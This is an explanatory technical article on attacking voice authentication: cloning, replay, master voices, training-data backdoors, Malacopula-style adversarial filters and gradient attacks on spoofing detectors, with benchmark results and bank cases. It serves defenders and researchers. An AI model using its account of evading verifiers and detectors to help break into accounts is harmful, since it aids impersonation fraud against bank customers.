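Someone who perturbs a recording for privacy wants the software to miss a true match, while someone attacking a bank wants it to accept a false one. The attacker can often achieve this without a perturbation, for example by cloning the customer's voice. Cloned speech contains different traces from a perturbed recording, so a defence against one may fail against the other.

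### What each attack changes

Spoofing means presenting replayed, synthesised or converted speech as a genuine user's voice. In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the victim. Speech synthesis generates new sentences from text in the victim's voice, and voice conversion makes another person's speech sound like the victim's. "Voice cloning" usually refers to either synthesis or conversion. An adversarial example, by contrast, can sound exactly like the attacker.

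| Attack | What the attacker does | Sounds like the victim | What the attack has to get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Plays a genuine recording | Yes | Verifier and any liveness check |
| Speech synthesis | Generates speech from text | Yes | Verifier and any detector of synthetic speech |
| Voice conversion | Converts another person's speech | Yes | Verifier and any detector of synthetic speech |
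| Adversarial example | Makes small changes to a recording | Not necessarily | Verifier and any detector of altered audio |
| Master voice | Optimises one recording to match many users | No | Verifier, whoever the user is |
| Backdoor | Plants examples in the training data | No | Checks on the training data, then the verifier |

A good clone can also deceive a bank employee or a relative on the phone. A lightly perturbed recording of the attacker can't.

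Perturbations designed to fool speech recognisers can also affect speaker recognition. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, perturbed recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe them as chosen phrases, then compared the speaker embeddings before and after. At a threshold that accepts 0.1% of impostors, ECAPA-TDNN still matched every speaker when the target phrase was "yes", but only 44% when it was one very long sentence. Such an attack could make a system reject a legitimate user, but it would not help a particular impostor gain access.

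### Master voices and backdoors

A master voice is a recording that passes for many people at once. The attacker needs neither a sample of the victim's voice nor the victim's name, which would suit someone who finds a locked phone in the street. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, start from an ordinary recording and change it to raise its average similarity to a stand-in population. If f is the recording's embedding, f_u is that of person u, and similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, then

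average over u of (f · f_u) = f · (average of f_u).

The search therefore alters the recording so that its embedding moves towards the average voice. This works because speaker embeddings cluster together. If they were spread evenly in all directions, their average would be zero and the search would have no direction to follow.

Marras and colleagues set the threshold so that an ordinary impostor would match 1% of users. On average, their master voices matched 69% of women and 38% of men in a population not used in the search. They attribute the difference between women and men to an accidental bias in the speaker networks. An attacker with several attempts can submit a different master voice each time, chosen to match users whom the earlier ones missed.

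An i-vector PLDA system subtracts the average training i-vector before scoring, which should remove features common to all voices but would not remove those shared only among women's voices or only among men's. Marras and colleagues used master voices to attack neural networks, so it is an open question how well they would work on i-vectors.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered recordings to the training data before anyone enrols, so that the model accepts a particular sound, the trigger, as a match for whoever is enrolled. *MASTERKEY* (2023) describes a trigger designed for victims unknown to the attacker. It succeeded every time when 15% of the training data was poisoned, and about half the time at 3%. Few outsiders could alter that much of a bank's own data, but a developer who trains on recordings collected from the web, or downloads a ready-made model, relies on data or a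 model that strangers could have altered.

### Detectors and how they work with a verifier

A speaker verifier compares voices, so a close copy of the right voice should score well. Engineers therefore add an anti-spoofing detector, also called a countermeasure, trained on labelled examples to separate genuine speech from fakes. The detector RawNet2 applies a bank of filters to four seconds of raw waveform and looks for patterns in the result. AASIST builds on RawNet2 and also relates patterns in time to patterns in frequency. Newer detectors start from a self-supervised speech model such as wav2vec 2.0.

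Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, describe the main ways to combine the two. In a cascade, the detector screens each recording and passes only those it accepts to the verifier. An end-to-end system computes one embedding for both jobs, which is cheaper but usually less accurate, because the jobs conflict. Their own system runs one large speech model with separate small add-ons for each job, then multiplies the results:

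combined score = σ(s) × p.

Here s is the cosine similarity between the two voices, σ is the sigmoid function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), and p is the detector's probability that the speech is genuine.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A genuine user with s = 0.7 and p = 0.99 scores 0.66 and is accepted. An impostor speaking normally, with s = 0.1 and the same p, scores 0.52 and is rejected. A clone with s = 0.7 that the detector catches, at p = 0.05, scores 0.03 and is also rejected. But if the impostor adds a perturbation that raises s to 0.7 and leaves p at 0.99, the score is 0.66, the same as the genuine user's. The detector helps against this attack only if the perturbation resembles the fakes it was trained to detect.

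### ASVspoof 5

*SASV 2022* (2022) reported that the best system in a competition on spoofing-aware verification had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.13%. The organisers hoped that this would ease concerns about spoofing. The next large competition, ASVspoof 5 (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), was much harder. It used about 2,000 audiobook readers who had recorded themselves on many kinds of device, whereas earlier editions had used about 100 speakers recorded in a soundproofed room.

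The attacks were also stronger. Contributors cloned the readers' voices, tested the clones on a stand-in verifier and several stand-in detectors, and used the results to tune their generators. The test set contained 16 attacks absent from the training data, seven of which added an adversarial filter to a cloned voice. The organisers' ECAPA-TDNN verifier had an EER of about 5% without spoofing, and the attacks raised it well above that.

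One track tested detectors alone, on 138,688 genuine and 542,086 spoofed recordings. The other tested verification and detection together and ranked systems by a weighted cost:

cost = 1.58 × share of users rejected + 0.16 × share of impostors accepted + 0.84 × share of spoofs accepted.

A system that accepts everyone has a cost of 1. One that rejects 2% of users and accepts 5% of impostors and 5% of spoofs has a cost of about 0.08. The next table gives each system's lowest cost across all thresholds. The best entries in the two tracks sometimes came from different teams, and the second track used fewer types of compression.

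| System | Detector's EER | Cost with verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier with no detector | does not apply | 0.687 |
| AASIST baseline | 29.1% | 0.681 |
| Best entry using only the supplied data | 8.6% | 0.281 |
| Best entry using outside data | 2.6% | 0.076 |
| Farhadipour and colleagues, 2026 | 3.6% | 0.092 |

AASIST had done well on earlier data, but here adding it to the verifier made almost no difference. Outside data helped a great deal, mostly through self-supervised models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary speech. All the top entries in the second track combined a separate verifier and detector.

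An operator also has to choose a threshold, which would have been difficult with several top detectors because their scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of expressing how much more likely a recording was to be genuine than fake. At the threshold calculated from the competition's assumed penalties for errors, the detector with the 2.6% EER would have accepted every spoof. A bank could avoid this by setting the threshold using its own recordings, provided that they resembled the attacks it would face.

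Detectors have improved quickly since then. In November 2026, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* that their company's commercial detector had an EER of 0.14% on the same 680,774 recordings. It missed 302 fakes and wrongly flagged 219 genuine recordings. They cite EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% for four rival products. If one call in 1,000 were an attack, the detector, with its false alarm rate of 0.16%, would flag fewer than two genuine callers for each attack.

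The same detector did much worse on other material. It missed 21% of the fakes in a collection from social media. In another test it caught 99.8% of cloned voices supplied as files, but only 57.6% of those played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. Playback seems to hide many of the traces that a speech generator leaves.

A detector of synthetic voices accepted replayed recordings of real speech as genuine 99.4% of the time. That is correct in a test for AI-generated speech, but in a bank it would be a successful replay attack. Such a detector therefore can't replace a liveness check.

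### Malacopula, between spoofing and adversarial examples

One of the two adversarial filters in ASVspoof 5 is Malacopula, which Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Malacopula*. It takes speech that already imitates the victim and alters it so that it passes verification more often. If x is the cloned recording, the output is

x ∗ c₁ + x² ∗ c₂ + … + x^K ∗ c_K,

scaled to a fixed peak. The powers apply to each sample, c₁ to c_K are short lists of filter coefficients, and ∗ is the convolution used earlier to describe echoes. With K = 1 the filter can only strengthen, weaken or delay frequencies that are already present. The higher powers create new ones. Squaring a pure tone at 200 Hz, for example, produces a tone at 400 Hz.

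The attacker computes the filter's coefficients by gradient steps that bring the filtered clone's embedding closer to the victim's. One version of the filter has five branches of 257 coefficients each, or 1,285 in total, while perturbing every sample in three seconds of audio requires 48,000 values. The filter is specific to one victim and one cloning method, but the attacker can reuse it for any sentence.

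Todisco and colleagues computed the filters using the CAM++ network and chose the best version using ECAPA-TDNN. The filtered clones fooled both networks more often than unfiltered ones did, and also fooled a third network, ERes2Net, which was not used in the attack. Filtering greatly reduced the clones' quality. On an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings, from 1 to 5, most unfiltered clones scored around 3 or 4 and most filtered ones between 1 and 2.

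Malacopula is a spoofing attack because it presents synthetic speech as the victim's. It also uses an adversarial method, optimising the recording against a speaker model, but it does not produce adversarial examples in the strict sense because it has no perturbation budget and people can hear the distortion. The attack by Hwang and colleagues, which uses a system's scores to search over synthetic voices, is a similar hybrid of spoofing and adversarial attack. Knowing which traces an attack leaves is more useful to a defender than classifying it.

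The filter's traces were obvious in the first tests, where AASIST detected filtered clones more easily than unfiltered ones for 11 of 13 cloning methods. But those tests used clean studio recordings, and Todisco and colleagues warn that the filter's effects resemble background or channel noise. Results on the noisier recordings of ASVspoof 5 partly support this warning. A verifier with built-in spoofing detection, described in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), had particular trouble with six of the seven filtered attacks, three of which used Malacopula.

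### Attacks on the detectors

The other filter, Malafide, targets the detector instead of the verifier. It is linear, so it can't add new frequencies. In a later paper on the competition, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that many of the 53 teams' systems performed well, but adversarial attacks and neural codecs made them less accurate. The commercial detector from November 2026 caught nearly every type of attack in the test set at least 99.9% of the time, including those with the filters. But the attackers had tuned their filters against older detectors, so the result measures resistance to attacks transferred from other systems. Selvarajan and colleagues note that their kind of test does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

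In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) used two white-box attacks, FGSM and PGD, to perturb the features of recordings from an earlier ASVspoof competition, then rebuilt audio from the altered features. The table gives the EER of their most accurate detector, which was 3.9% without an attack.

| Budget on the features | FGSM | PGD |
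|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| ε = 1 | 36.5% | 54.4% |
| ε = 5 | 48.5% | 93.1% |

At the largest perturbation budget, PGD made the detector rate most fakes as more genuine than real speech. Five listeners who were asked which of two recordings matched a reference chose correctly 48.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested newer detectors and also found large drops in performance under FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

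To enter an account, an attacker needs a single recording that passes both the verifier and the detector. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* argues that defences that treat these two goals separately are almost certain to be incomplete. The perturbation needed depends on the audio the attacker starts with. A clone may already pass the verifier, so the perturbation only has to hide it from the detector. With live speech, which may already pass the detector, the perturbation only has to change the apparent speaker without leaving suspicious traces.

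Multiplying the two scores does not stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the gradient of the product and raise both scores at once. The survey recommends adversarial training of the detector as a minimum, along with random prompts and small random delays to disrupt the attacker's optimisation.

### Limits on how often a detector can fail

A detector's error rate on one collection of fake speech may not hold for another. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an upper limit on how often a detector will mistake speech from a given generator for genuine speech. The method needs only the detector's outputs.

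Let q be the probability of "genuine" that the detector assigns to a fake. It makes a mistake when q is above ½. For any positive number t, the quantity exp(t(q - ½)) is then above 1, and otherwise it is still above 0. Therefore

share of mistakes ≤ average of exp(t(q - ½)).

The method generates many fakes in several batches, calculates this average for each batch, and looks for the t that gives the lowest limit. It divides the largest batch average by a safety factor δ below 1, because a finite sample may miss rare failures.

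The limit can be far above the true error rate. Suppose a detector gives q = 0.1 for 95% of fakes and q = 0.9 for the other 5%. It misclassifies 5% of the fakes, but the average is 44% even with the best t. Dividing by δ = 0.9 raises the limit to 48%, and dividing by δ = 0.5 would raise it to 87%.

Kushnir and colleagues applied the method to a detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. They then trained the detector further on a tenth of each generator's clips and tested it on the rest.

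| Speech generator | Safety factor δ | Limit before further training | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 0.75 | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Silero | 0.5 | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 0.9 | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| F5-TTS | 0.9 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 0.5 | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| Finevoice | 0.5 | 14.5% | 7.2% |

Examples from a generator clearly help the detector recognise more of that generator's output. The rows are harder to compare with one another because their safety factors differ. For instance, ElevenLabs' 33.1% is twice its largest batch average of about 16.5%, while CosyVoice's figure is only 1.1 times its largest batch average.

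Some of the limits are also less certain than intended. The researchers aimed for a one-in-a-million chance that a limit was too low. But for ElevenLabs after further training, they estimated one component of that chance at 0.4%, probably because they had only 3,000 clips per calculation.

The guaranteed limits cover only clips sampled at random from a generator's ordinary output. They do not cover an attacker who searches for the rare clip that passes or adds a filter such as Malafide. Certified smoothing covers deliberate changes, but only very small ones.

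### Known cases and what banks use

Cloned voices have passed automated checks at banks. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that he had used a synthetic copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. The next month, Guardian Australia described a similar test on Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, and in November 2024 a BBC reporter got past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. The journalists were testing their own accounts, using personal details that a thief would have had to find out. Their tests show that the attack works but provide little evidence of how often criminals use it.

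Most reported frauds with AI impersonation deceive people, so they are not evidence about voice logins. In October 2026, McConvey reported that fraudsters had used AI impersonation in a messaging fraud to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram (*Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*). The report does not establish that they cloned a voice, let alone that a cloned voice passed an automated check. People are an attractive target because listeners recognise current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time, according to a finding cited by Selvarajan and colleagues.

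Some large providers have moved away from voice authentication. Microsoft announced a retirement date of September 2025 for Azure's speaker recognition service, the target of several experiments described earlier. Amazon set May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, its service for call centres. Voice cloning may not have been the reason for either decision.

It is less clear which banks still use voice identification in late 2026. *MASTERKEY* listed services at Chase, Navy Federal Credit Union, First Horizon and Eastern Bank in 2023, but some of these may have closed since. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (October 2026), Italian banks explained how they guard against access with cloned voices, which suggests that at least some still relied on voice recognition.

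In October 2024, the New York State Department of Financial Services told the companies it supervises to consider avoiding authentication by text message, voice or video. It recommended factors that deepfakes cannot imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. These also protect against adversarial perturbations because they don't depend on the caller's voice.

Cloning is easier than adversarial perturbation. An attacker needs a short recording of the victim and a consumer tool, and can try the same clone on a bank's staff if the automated system rejects it. Perturbations take more expertise, but in 2023 tests on Azure's speaker recognition, the perturbation attack QFA2SR succeeded far more often than a public cloning tool. Cloning tools have improved since, so the gap may have closed. Detectors of synthetic speech have also improved, which could make perturbed human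 speech more attractive to attackers who can produce it.

The perturbation attacks on commercial services described in earlier sections were all researchers' tests, and no criminal use of one against a deployed voice login is widely known. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a perturbed call may sound like a slightly noisy line, and a bank that later discovers the theft would have to analyse the recording to tell a perturbation from a clone or an ordinary false match.
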